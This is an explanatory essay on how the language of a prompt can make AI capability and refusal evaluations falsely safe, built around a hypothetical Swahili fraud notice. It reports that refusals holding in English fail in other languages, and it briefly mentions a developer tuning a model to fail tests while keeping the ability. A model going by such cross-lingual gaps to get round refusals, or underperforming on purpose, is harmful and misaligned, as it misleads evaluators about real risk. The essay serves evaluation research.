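# Elicitation gaps across languages: how the language of a prompt can make an AI evaluation falsely safe

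## What it means to test a model in one language

AI developers and government institutes test language models for dangerous abilities, usually before release, and do much of that testing in English. But a model's score on a task can change when only the language of the test changes, and it may refuse a harmful request in one language and answer it in another. An evaluator who tests in only one language can therefore misjudge the risk, and may well judge the model safer than it is.

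Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help a fraudster in a Tanzanian town. The evaluator asks in English for a Swahili notice that announces a new charge and appears to come from the local authority. The model writes twenty drafts. A Swahili-speaking reviewer finds most of them stiff, with the wrong name for the office and phrasing that reads like a translation, and judges only three convincing. The evaluator records low risk. That rating may be correct, but a fraudster who lives in the town would ask in Swahili, and the evaluator did not test how well the model responds to such requests.

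### From a score to a verdict

Evaluators rarely measure the harm itself, for reasons of ethics and cost. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's indirect method. The developer first sets a capability threshold, the level of ability that would significantly increase a person's power to cause severe harm. It then scores the model on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real task and should correlate closely with it. A score well short of the threshold goes into an "inability safety case", an argument that release is acceptable because the model lacks the ability. The paper is concerned with harm on the scale of a biological weapon, but testing whether a model can forge a notice about a local charge, a far smaller harm, relies on the same kind of inference.

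*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a stricter reading of the score. It requires a capability evaluation to produce an upper limit on some measure of the risk from the model once people are using it. For the Swahili notice, that measure might be the number of residents who pay the invented charge. The proxy task might be to write a notice that Swahili readers cannot tell from a real one, and the evaluator would have to extrapolate from the model's performance on that task to the number of payments.

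One convincing notice is enough to prove that the model can write one, but seventeen bad ones show only that it failed under that set-up. This is why *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound. The evaluator needs an upper bound, which the raw score does not provide. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

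A test of refusal instead measures whether a model will help when it is able to. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues distinguished between what a model can do and what it tends to do, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) relies on that distinction. Developers teach refusal late in training, using examples of harmless replies and comparisons that mark the harmless reply as better. Evaluators then send the model harmful requests and measure the share that get a harmful answer, which is called the harmful-response rate or, in many papers, the attack success rate.

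If the model declines to write the notice, a refusal test counts that as a success for safety, but a capability evaluator learns nothing about the model's Swahili. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, lists ethical refusals in its guidelines as "spurious" failures, along with software bugs and formatting slips, because a little more training would probably remove them. It advises evaluators to fix such failures and rerun the task, or to count the run as a success. If some of the seventeen bad drafts were really refusals, the evaluator would have recorded unwillingness as lack of skill.

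### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, examples or further training. Shah and colleagues define capability elicitation as finding the score a model would probably reach after as much extra work as a motivated bad actor would put in, through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), better prompts or more computing time per answer. The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, defines elicitation more broadly, to include bringing out a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

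Evaluators actively elicit a model's abilities partly because someone who steals a model, or downloads an open one, can undo its refusal training with fine-tuning. Another reason is that new techniques keep turning up after release. Shah and colleagues cite Glazunov and Brand (2024), who improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times with changes that included tools and step-by-step reasoning. Active elicitation also guards against a developer who has tuned a model to fail the test while keeping the ability.

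How much elicitation is enough remains unsettled. Another technique will always draw out a little more capability, and Shah and colleagues leave open where to stop. Under the Code of Practice, evaluators should at least match the elicitation skills of the misuse actors in the risk scenario and the conditions under which people will use the model. A developer's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has a similar rule.

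Language should be an easy case under such a rule. Whether a small-time fraudster would pay for fine-tuning is debatable, but a Tanzanian fraudster can clearly write in Swahili. Yet the Code's examples of elicitation measures (computing time, rate limits, the software around the model, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering) do not include language, so a developer has to interpret "prompt engineering" as covering it.

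The elicitation gap is the difference between what realistic effort could get out of a model and what a test measured. Write s(c) for the model's score under set-up c, and let C be all the set-ups that a determined user could realistically try. For a test under one set-up c₀:

elicitation gap = (highest s(c) over all c in C) − s(c₀)

In the notice case, s(c₀) is 3 in 20, or 15%. If the best set-up within the fraudster's reach would have given 12 in 20, the gap is 45 percentage points. Nobody observes the maximum directly, so evaluators estimate it. A companion report, METR (2024), suggests adding a safety margin for future improvements.

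*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability, with no account of how that capability was elicited, is a claim about one testing configuration. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the full texts on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning mode was on or off. They also show how small shortfalls could compound. If nine settings each keep 95% of a model's ability, and the losses are independent, 63% remains; at 90% each, 39% remains. They concede that real settings interact and can make up for one another, so these figures are a warning rather than an estimate. Language is another such setting. For example, "the model writes poor Swahili notices" should read "the model wrote poor Swahili notices when we asked in English, gave no examples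 and had one reviewer grade them".

### The languages inside one test

"We tested it in Swahili" is ambiguous because a single test can involve up to five languages, and an evaluator can change each one without changing the others.

| Language | What it covers in the notice case | How to vary it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions to the model | Give the same instructions in Swahili |
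| Content | Any facts or sample documents that the model works from | Supply the same documents in English instead of Swahili |
| Reasoning | The model's written thinking before it answers | Tell the model to think in Swahili, and check that it does |
| Response | The notice | Ask for the same notice in English |
| Grading | The text that the grader reads and the rubric the grader applies | Score the same drafts in Swahili, then again in English translation |

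An in-language prompt is written in the language the task belongs to, here Swahili. The grader may be a person or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. Each variation isolates a different fault. If the model writes a good notice in English but a poor one in Swahili, it can work out what the notice should contain but fails to write it in Swahili. If the score changes when only the grading language changes, the problem lies with the grader, because the drafts are the same.

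*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) varied three of the roles a language can play in a test. It tested 20 models on all 27 combinations of prompt, content and response language across English, Spanish and Chinese, using short tasks such as picking out the valid deadline from a text that revises it. An answer succeeded only if it had the right meaning, language and format. Success averaged 81.9% for English responses, 71.1% for Spanish and 70.6% for Chinese, a spread of 11 points. The spread was 3 points across content languages and 2 points across prompt languages.

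If that carried over to Swahili, the evaluator's English prompt would matter much less than the Swahili output. It may not, because all three languages are rich in training text and the tasks needed no local knowledge. Part of the spread also comes from a strict language rule, which counted a leftover English "Room" in a Spanish answer as a failure. The rule doesn't explain all of it, since accuracy of meaning also fell, from 94% for English responses to 85% for Chinese. Chinese responses did as well as English ones on the extraction task, where answers were shortest. A notice is longer than a deadline, so performance would probably drop more on a notice.

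To measure the effect of reasoning language, an evaluator has to vary it separately from the language of the prompt. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave nine models moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and told them to reason in English or Chinese, in all four combinations. Changing the reasoning language shifted the verdicts by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the dilemma. The study measured moral verdicts rather than skill at writing notices, but the design would work for either. It had to drop Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini from the comparison because they did not reason in Chinese even when explicitly told to. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models may fall back on a preferred thinking language, typically English, whatever the instruction.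 So an evaluator who writes in Swahili may be testing a model that reasons in English.

### Why models are uneven across languages

Researchers call a language higher-resource or lower-resource depending on how much text in it exists for training models, but the labels are rough. One common rule counts a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Swahili falls below that line, but *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) treats it as mid-resource, between Hausa and French, because it appears in more curated datasets than Hausa does. Others use the six classes of Joshi and colleagues (2020). *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), for example, applies them to 18 languages and puts English in the top class, "The Winners".

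Some of what a model learns in one language transfers to others. A model that learns to plan a letter from English text can use that skill in Swahili. Other knowledge appears mostly in text written in the language itself, such as the set phrases of an official announcement or the name townspeople use for the ward office. When there is little such text, the model has few chances to learn them, and what it does learn may come out more readily in response to a Swahili prompt than an English one. A model can therefore be strong at one part of a Swahili task and weak at another, and the language of the test affects which the test reveals.

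Refusal is uneven across languages for a partly separate reason, which is that it depends on a much smaller body of data that somebody has to write or translate for each language. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 datasets and found no native-language coverage of self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. Developers may have private data that fills some of this gap. Still, a model could easily know enough Swahili to help the fraudster even if its refusal training contained hardly any Swahili.

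### Falsely safe results

A test result is falsely safe when it places a model below a danger threshold, or indicates that the model refuses harmful requests, but better measurement would show otherwise. The language of the prompt can cause this by lowering the model's capability score, or by lowering its rate of harmful responses, if the evaluator then mistakes the lower rate for refusal.

Testing only in English or only in the local language can understate a model's capability. The language gap is the model's score under a local-language prompt minus its score under an English prompt on the same items. When the gap is positive, English understates the model, as it may have done with the notice. When it is negative, an evaluator who tests only in Swahili gets a score that is too low. Negative gaps are common, and were once the standard finding. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity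 on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) recounts that Etxaniz and colleagues (2024) got better results from multilingual models with English prompts than with prompts in the target language. It also cites an objection from Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025), who hold that using English prompts to test non-English grammar confuses skill at the task with understanding of the language. This is a serious flaw for a linguist, but mostly acceptable for a safety evaluator, because the fraudster does not care which of the two produced a good notice, so the higher score is the one that matters.

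Harm rates mislead in a different way, by counting language failures as safe behaviour. A language failure is an answer that is harmless only because the model misunderstood the request or could not write a usable reply. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put 100 harmful requests to a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in English and five other languages. A quarter concerned copyrighted text. The model reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not do so in Yoruba, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics at all. A count of harmful answers would have made the model look better behaved in Yoruba. This apparent safety would disappear in a later model that wrote better Yoruba, even if its refusals had not changed.

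Gaikwad dropped those requests and counted the other 75. In English the model gave no unsafe answers. Across the five other languages it gave 35 in 375, or 9.3%, with Swahili and Bengali highest at 10.7%. English was the poor choice of test language here, because the model's refusals in English were real but did not hold in the other languages. The evidence is thin in places. The prompts were machine-translated, a small judge model labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers. Gaikwad claims only to show that such a gap can exist, and the pooled difference is large enough to support that (p = 0.0013).

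## Local knowledge measured in English and in the local language

In the notice case, the model would probably have understood instructions in Swahili a little less well than in English, but it might have recalled more of the local details it learned from Swahili text. A test score gives only the net result of these two effects.

Suppose a model understands 95% of questions in English and 80% in Swahili. When it understands a question about a local town, suppose it recalls the right fact 60% of the time in English and 75% of the time in Swahili. It will then answer 57% of these questions correctly in English and 60% in Swahili, a language gap of 3 points in favor of Swahili. Arithmetic requires no local knowledge, so if the model solves 90% of the sums it understands in either language, it scores 86% in English and 72% in Swahili. An evaluator who chose the test language based on the arithmetic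 scores would pick English and understate what the model knows about the town.

### How English came to be the default

The case for asking in English rests mostly on standard benchmarks. *Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; published at NAACL 2025) compared seven ways of prompting GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on six benchmarks and in 24 languages other than English. The results were clearest on school maths problems in lower-resource languages. GPT-3.5 solved 19% when the whole prompt was in the local language, 47% when it was told to reason step by step in English, and 73% when Google Translate first turned the problem into English. Across all six benchmarks, translation raised the average score in lower-resource languages from 41% to 59%.

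Most such benchmarks, though, were written in English and then translated. Translating a Telugu maths problem into English therefore roughly recovers the original, and the problem never depended on anything local. To test more ordinary use, Liu and colleagues took requests that people had shared from their own ChatGPT conversations in ten languages, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. Translating the request into English worked better for Llama-2 in every language. For GPT-3.5, the original wording worked better in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, and results in the lower-resource languages were mixed. GPT-4o also estimated that between 30% and 74% of the requests, depending on the language, needed local cultural knowledge. Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 are long out of date, and so are the figures, but the contrast between the two models has lasted better. The model with more skill in other languages gained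 less from translation into English.

Models can also score quite differently on questions written by local people than on translated questions. According to *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) compared the two kinds in 31 languages and found differences of more than 20 points for some model-language pairs. A benchmark of only translated English questions can measure comprehension, but it contains hardly any local facts for a model to recall.

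Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, separated the language of a question from the country it was about. They asked eight models everyday questions, such as the age at which children start preschool, in both English and the country's main language. Questions about China scored 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and questions about Indonesia scored 15.7 points higher in Indonesian. Questions about Iran scored 0.95 points lower in Persian, which the researchers attributed to models such as Bloomz-7B that were trained on little or no Persian.

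Some neurons in the models became highly active when a question was in the local language but not when the same question was in English. The share of such neurons tended to be larger for questions about the local culture than for questions about the United States. This fits the idea that models store some local facts in a way that makes them easier to retrieve in the local language, though it is only a correlation.

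*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* reports a similar pattern for knowledge of the language itself. A native-language prompt raised grammar scores in lower-resource languages above those calculated from the model's raw probabilities, but made almost no difference in higher-resource languages.

### Four kinds of local knowledge

These studies used models from 2023 and 2024. The largest recent test is *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with native speakers and regional associations to collect more than 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. The questions come from school and university exams, professional certificates and local licences such as driving tests, and about 78% of them had not appeared in an earlier benchmark. GPT-5.5 then translated every question into English, so each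 one exists in two versions.

The researchers sorted the questions by how local the answer is:

- Region-agnostic questions have the same answer everywhere, as in pure mathematics or physics.
- Region-conditional questions have an answer that changes with the jurisdiction, such as a speed limit or a voting age.
- Region-anchored questions concern one place, but widely available reference works contain the answer. A major war is an example.
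- Region-embedded questions concern one place and have an answer that appears mainly in local-language or specialist sources, such as a folk instrument or a minor historical figure.

A forged notice would draw on region-conditional knowledge (which charges the local authority may impose) and region-embedded knowledge (how the office words its announcements). GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions by type of knowledge. Two human annotators agreed on how to sort 76% of a sample of 100 questions, and GPT-5.5 agreed with a given annotator about 80% of the time, so the boundaries between the types are fuzzy.

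The table gives accuracy on the most local and the least local questions for the four commercial models in the study and for three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. All figures are percentages averaged over languages. The last column is the region-embedded gap minus the region-agnostic gap.

| Model | Agnostic: local / English | Gap | Embedded: local / English | Gap | Difference |
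|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 / 75.5 | +5.6 | 75.2 / 63.3 | +11.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 / 76.0 | +2.7 | 72.5 / 63.4 | +9.1 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 / 76.0 | +1.0 | 67.0 / 60.8 | +6.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 / 73.2 | −1.1 | 62.5 / 55.7 | +6.8 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 70.9 / 72.1 | −1.2 | 57.0 / 51.0 | +6.0 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 64.3 / 71.6 | −7.3 | 43.1 / 45.1 | −2.0 | 5.3 |
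| Llama 3.1-70B | 56.7 / 66.8 | −10.1 | 45.3 / 45.6 | −0.3 | 9.8 |

On region-embedded questions, every commercial model did better in the local language, by 6 to 12 points. If an evaluator had set a danger threshold at 70% on these questions, GPT-5.5 would have fallen below it in English and exceeded it in the local language. Of the 19 open-weight models in the main comparison, 16 scored higher in English, and the exceptions were Gemma 4-31B, Gemma 3-27B and Qwen 3.5-27B. No single test language is therefore best for all models, and the standard finding of a few years ago, that models do better in English, still holds for many open-weight models.

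An average can also hide disagreement between languages, so Romanou and colleagues tested each pair of model and language separately on all the region-dependent questions. Of 355 pairs with a commercial model, 210 showed a statistically clear difference between English and the local language, and the model did better in the local language in 208 of those. Of 1,800 pairs with an open-weight model, 855 showed a clear difference, and the model did better in English in 674 of those.

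A test in the local language alone misses some of what a model knows, even when the model does better in that language. GPT-5.5 answered 76.8% of region-dependent questions correctly in the original language, and a further 4.4% correctly only in English. Someone who asked in both languages and could recognise the right answer would therefore get 81.2% right.

### What the subtraction removes

GPT-5.5 scored 9.1 points higher in the local language on region-embedded questions. Local recall doesn't explain the whole gap, because the model also scored 2.7 points higher in the local language on region-agnostic questions. The second gap is odd, because a question in pure mathematics contains no local facts, and if the model understands English better, it should score lower in the local language.

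The most likely reason is a problem with the English versions of the questions. An exam board wrote the local version of each question, whereas GPT-5.5 translated it into English, and the researchers did not have people check all of the translations. A mistranslated term or a blurred distinction between two options lowers the English score but not the local one. Translation can also ruin a question about the language itself, and language and linguistics is the largest subject in the collection, with 28,000 questions. If translation lowered scores about equally on all questions, the region-agnostic gap would measure that loss plus any difference in comprehension, and subtracting it would leave 9.1 − 2.7 = 6.4 points for local recall.

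The two kinds of question probably don't lose equally in translation, because the name of a regional dish is harder to translate than an equation. If a ruined question lowers the model's accuracy from 72.5% to the 25% expected from guessing, a drop of 47.5 points, GPT-5.5 would have to have ruined about one region-embedded question in seven to produce the whole 6.4 points, on top of whatever damage it did to the region-agnostic ones. That rate seems high for the larger languages, but it may not be for Tangale or Jju, two Nigerian languages in the collection.

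Every question came with an instruction that named the country it was from, so a question about a speed limit still identified the country when it was asked in English. Missing information about the country is therefore not a plausible explanation for the difference between the two languages. The causes that Romanou and colleagues could not exclude include tokenisation (how a model splits text into pieces), sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, translation quality and the mix of languages in the training data.

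The last column of the table is positive for the open-weight models too. Llama 3.1-70B does no better in the local language than in English on region-embedded questions, but it does 10 points worse on region-agnostic ones, so the local language seems to offset some of the loss when the facts are local. Part of this effect comes from guessing. Random guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%, so a model that scores 45% can't drop as far as one that scores 67%.

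Romanou and colleagues ran a different subtraction, which at first seems to contradict this one. They counted how many of the questions a model got right in English it got wrong in the original language. For 16 of 20 open-weight models, that share was larger for region-dependent questions than for region-agnostic ones, by at most 5.8 points. They interpreted the excess as regional knowledge that the model can produce in English but not in the original language. I expect lucky guesses to explain some of the excess as well. Region-dependent questions are harder for these models, so more of their correct English answers are guesses, and a guess is less likely to be right in both languages.

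 The two calculations condition on different things, and both can be right.

### Questions that no language brings out

Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" when the 23 models in the comparison, taken together, did no better than chance on both the English and the original version. Among region-anchored and region-embedded questions, 13.6% were knowledge-dark. The share was 34% for Ghana, 30% for Nigeria, 25% for Ethiopia and 15% for Kenya.

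Changing the language of the prompt will not help with these questions, so a low score on them is evidence of what the models have learned. However, this applies only to unaided recall. A model with a search tool could look the fact up, and next year's models may have learned it. The label also describes the models as a group, so the best of them may know some of the answers. On about half of Ghana's dark questions, the models did significantly worse than chance, which means they tended to pick the same wrong option. A shared misconception or a mistake in the answer key could cause that.

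### The Masked Advantage

In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) aimed to measure comprehension and recall separately. They tested 79 models in 13 languages, from Chinese and French to Nepali and Telugu, with two pools of multiple-choice questions. The general pool has 2,058 questions that need no local knowledge, taken from Global-MMLU, a translated version of an English exam benchmark. The cultural pool has questions from local exams and regional benchmarks, and native speakers confirmed that each one needs local knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions into English. Each model answered both pools in English and in the local language.

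Subtracting raw percentages across the two pools would be misleading, because one pool may simply be harder, and a fall from 95% to 90% does not mean the same as a fall from 55% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the one-parameter logistic model, also known as the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for exams:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability of the model and b is the difficulty of the question. The log-odds of a correct answer, ln(P / (1 − P)), then equal θ − b. Each model gets four abilities, one for each pool in each language, while a question keeps the same difficulty in both languages. When a model answers the same question in two languages, b cancels and only the difference in ability remains. The three quantities of interest are:

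GlobalGap = θ(general, local) − θ(general, English)

LocalGap = θ(cultural, local) − θ(cultural, English)

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap represents comprehension. LocalGap is the language gap on local questions, measured in log-odds instead of percentage points. KnowledgeGap is the part of LocalGap that comprehension does not account for. A positive value means that the local language gives better access to local knowledge.

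On questions with no local content, GlobalGap averaged −0.79 in log-odds and was not positive for any combination of model and language in the main comparison. This is a large loss in accuracy. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English, its log-odds would fall from 0 to −0.79 in the local language, which gives a chance of 1 / (1 + e^0.79), or about 31%. An 80% chance in English would fall to about 64%.

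Results for LocalGap were mixed, while KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of combinations. The averages by resource level, on the scale of Joshi and colleagues (2020), show how these two results are related.

| Resource level | Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
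| 4 | Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

In Telugu and Nepali, a model has about a 43% chance of answering a cultural question that it has an even chance of answering in English. If weaker comprehension were the only influence, its chance would be 23%. Because the model still does worse than in English, an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would see no sign of better recall, which is the "masked" advantage of the title. In French and Chinese, where models lose less comprehension, they do better in the local language than in English, with a LocalGap of +0.42 and +0.48.

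LocalGap also varied with where a model was developed. Models from Chinese developers had a LocalGap of +1.07 on Chinese questions, compared with +0.28 for all other models. The two models from the United Arab Emirates had a LocalGap of +0.82 on Arabic questions, compared with −0.12 for the others. The commercial models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) had among the smallest comprehension losses and a positive LocalGap in most languages, which agrees with the INCLUDE-2.0 results.

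For a safety evaluator, LocalGap matters more than KnowledgeGap because it reflects what a fraudster could get from the model as it is. KnowledgeGap is relevant to what further training might bring out. Zhang and colleagues tested five models that developers had adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five had a positive LocalGap in their own language, averaging 0.52 higher than general models in the same languages. This compares different models, so it doesn't show what adaptation did to any one of them. Still, a model that does poorly in Greek today may be closer to doing well than its score suggests if a determined user can afford to fine-tune it.

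### Whether translation changes the difficulty

All of this assumes that a question is equally difficult in both languages. If translation makes every question in a pool harder by some amount d, this has the same effect in the model as lower ability, because θ − (b + d) = (θ − d) − b. The extra difficulty therefore lowers the estimate of ability.

The direction of translation makes this worse. The general questions began in English, so any loss in translation lowers the local score and makes GlobalGap too negative. The cultural questions began in the local language, so any loss lowers the English score and makes LocalGap too positive. Both errors push KnowledgeGap up:

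estimated KnowledgeGap = true KnowledgeGap + d(general) + d(cultural)

Zhang and colleagues paid native speakers to rate every English translation of the cultural questions, and dropped any that did not get the top mark. The raters judged between 0% (Telugu) and 7% (Nepali) of the translations poor, with most languages under 3%. One ruined question in seven would be a lot compared with those rates. This also modestly supports the INCLUDE-2.0 result, although GPT-5.5 translated those questions and the collection includes many smaller languages. The raters did not check the general questions, which Zhang and colleagues took unchanged from Global-MMLU.

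In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested the assumption on Global-MMLU in seven languages and on 250 translated maths problems in eleven. They fitted the one-parameter model separately in each language, using about 100 open models, and compared how the questions ranked by difficulty. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is an identical order, agreement ranged from 0.51 to 0.66 across the subject areas of Global-MMLU and was 0.54 for the maths problems. Agreement was higher for science questions (0.65) than for the rest (0.56), and Swahili was a consistent outlier. The instability was concentrated in particular questions. Some maths problems kept nearly the same rank in every language, while others moved across most of the range.

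So the assumption is false for individual questions. That alone need not invalidate the measured gaps, because if some questions get harder and others easier, the changes largely cancel over 2,058 general questions. They cancel less well in the cultural pools, some of which are small. The French result rests on 139 questions, the Polish on 75 and the Japanese on 73. A shift that affects a whole pool does not cancel, and the method of Dhar and colleagues cannot detect it, since it sets aside overall differences between languages to find the anomalous questions.

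*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) gives evidence on shifts of that kind. It describes a paired test of 25 models on two benchmarks, each in English, a human translation and a translation by a language model. On Belebele, a reading test, the models averaged 98.8% in English, 94.1% on the human translations and 97.7% on the machine translations. On XNLI, a test of logical inference, the figures were 91.2%, 81.2% and 87.1%. The machine translations probably stay closer to the English wording, which makes them easier for a model but not better as translations. Using machine instead of human translations raised the average by about 0.45 in log-odds on XNLI and almost 1.0 on Belebele, compared with an average KnowledgeGap of about 0.75. These shifts are rough conversions from pooled averages, but they put the possible error from translation in the same range as the KnowledgeGap.

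The two studies disagree about general knowledge, which is the clearest sign of trouble. INCLUDE-2.0 used region-agnostic questions originally written in the local language, and three of its four commercial models did better in that language. *The Masked Advantage* used general questions originally written in English, and every model did better in English, including close relatives of the same commercial models. In both studies, models usually did better in the questions' original language. The English questions have also been public for years, so they may have been in some models' training data. The true comprehension gap for a strong commercial model is probably somewhere between the two estimates and may be small.

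Guessing adds a smaller error. The one-parameter model doesn't account for it, so lucky answers raise the ability estimate. Suppose a language model knows 50% of the general questions in English and 31% in the local language, and guesses among four options otherwise. It also knows 30% of the cultural questions in English, and weaker comprehension of the local language lowers its ability by the same amount on both pools. It has no recall advantage, yet the calculation gives a KnowledgeGap of about 0.15, because guessing shrinks the gap between languages more on the harder cultural questions. More complex statistical models include a guessing term, but Dhar and colleagues found that the one-parameter version carried over between languages most reliably.

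Asking in the local language probably helps strong models with local questions, since INCLUDE-2.0 and *The Masked Advantage* both find this, on largely different questions and with different translators. The evidence that nearly every model has a hidden advantage of about 0.75 log-odds is much weaker. Translation accounts for some of that figure, and nobody has yet measured how much.

### Tasks other than exam questions

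Four-option exam questions are a poor proxy for writing a notice. There is less evidence from other kinds of task, and it is more mixed.

Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CulturALL*, wrote 2,610 practical problems in 14 languages, covering 51 regions. Each describes a situation, such as choosing flowers for a particular festival, and the model has to work out which local custom applies and use it to reach a short answer. The best set-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, solved 44.5% in the original languages and 36.4% in English translation, a gap of +8.1 points. This gap is close to those in INCLUDE-2.0, though the task is harder and more realistic. However, Lin and colleagues compared the original and English versions on only this set-up, and GPT-4o produced the translations, which people reviewed. They had also removed every problem that all 15 of their set-ups solved in the original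 language, which if anything made the gap smaller. Web search raised the score in the original languages by 6.6 points, so part of the advantage over English may come from finding better pages.

*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on a test of emotional response, where models did better with English prompts than with prompts in the culture's own language. The test asks a model to predict how people from a given culture would feel about a situation. White lanterns, for example, might suggest mourning to one reader and a festival to another. On Japanese items with pictures, Gemma 3-27B scored 44.1% with an English prompt, 39.3% with an Arabic one and 30.5% with a Japanese one. Dai and colleagues suggest that matching the language may bring out stereotypes. But they compared prompt languages on two open-weight models, Gemma 3-27B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B,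 and INCLUDE-2.0 suggests that models of that size and generation would have little or no local-language advantage. It is unknown whether a stronger model would behave the same way on this test.

The study closest to the notice case is *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, by Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026). They wrote 296 questions about Igbo customs, from proverbs to funerals, and asked each one both as a multiple-choice question and as a request for a short explanation. A native-speaking linguist graded explanations from eight models on 59 of the questions. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash gave more accurate explanations when the prompt moved from English to Igbo, with its factual accuracy score rising from 0.24 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 2. Six models showed no clear change, mostly because their knowledge was very limited in both languages, and Llama 3.1 8B got worse.

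On the multiple-choice questions, the same models all did worse in Igbo, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which lost 1.1 points. An evaluator using those results would have reached a different conclusion. The English scores were close to the ceiling (Llama 3.3 70B got 99%), which left little room for a gain in Igbo. They also overstated what the models knew. On the 59 graded questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right option 97% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation 26% of the time. A fraudster needs the model to supply the right details itself, which is closer to explaining an answer than to choosing one. The study had one grader, 59 questions and models that were old by the time it came out, so the Gemini result is tentative until better studies follow it up. It does suggest that a multiple-choice test can get even the direction of the language gap wrong.

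Free writing also exposes weak command of the language more than a multiple-choice test does. Five of the eight models wrote significantly worse when Uzor and colleagues prompted them partly in Igbo, and the two smallest Llama models often produced repetitive or nonsensical text. For models like those, an English prompt is a better measure of what they know.

### One language, several countries

A prompt in the local language does not identify the user's country. Romanou and colleagues found that the local-language advantage differed between countries that share a language. On average, the 22 models scored 3.6 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions from mainland China, but 1.2 points lower on questions from Hong Kong. The advantage of Spanish was larger than usual for Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and smaller than usual for Panama and Uruguay.

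*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports a similar limit for social norms. Four models estimated how people in different societies judge everyday behaviour, and the researchers compared the estimates with survey answers. Prompts in the local language reduced the error slightly in 16 societies and made the models' answers differ more from one society to the next. When the researchers tested every combination of four societies and four languages, the extra variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

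Swahili has the same problem. INCLUDE-2.0 contains 491 Swahili questions, 482 from Kenya and 9 from Tanzania. An evaluator who relied on its Swahili score to judge the notice would mostly learn what the model knows about Kenya.

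## The language a model reasons and acts in

Models tend to reason in English whatever language the user writes in, because developers teach them to reason mainly with English examples. A model given a Swahili prompt, for example, usually replies in Swahili but is still likely to reason in English.

In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how often open-weight models reason in one language and answer in another. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in more than 90% of the cases analysed. The answers were in the user's language, so someone who read only the answers would not notice. Models sometimes reasoned in the question's language or in Chinese when asked in Japanese or Korean, but consistently reasoned in English when asked in Swahili or Telugu.

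Asking a model to think in another language often fails. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight models hard questions in eleven languages and told them which language to think in. On competition maths, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 thought in the requested language 46% of the time. When told to think in French, it almost always thought in English, and when told to think in Japanese, it mostly thought in Chinese. The full-sized R1, with 671 billion parameters, had the same trouble with French.

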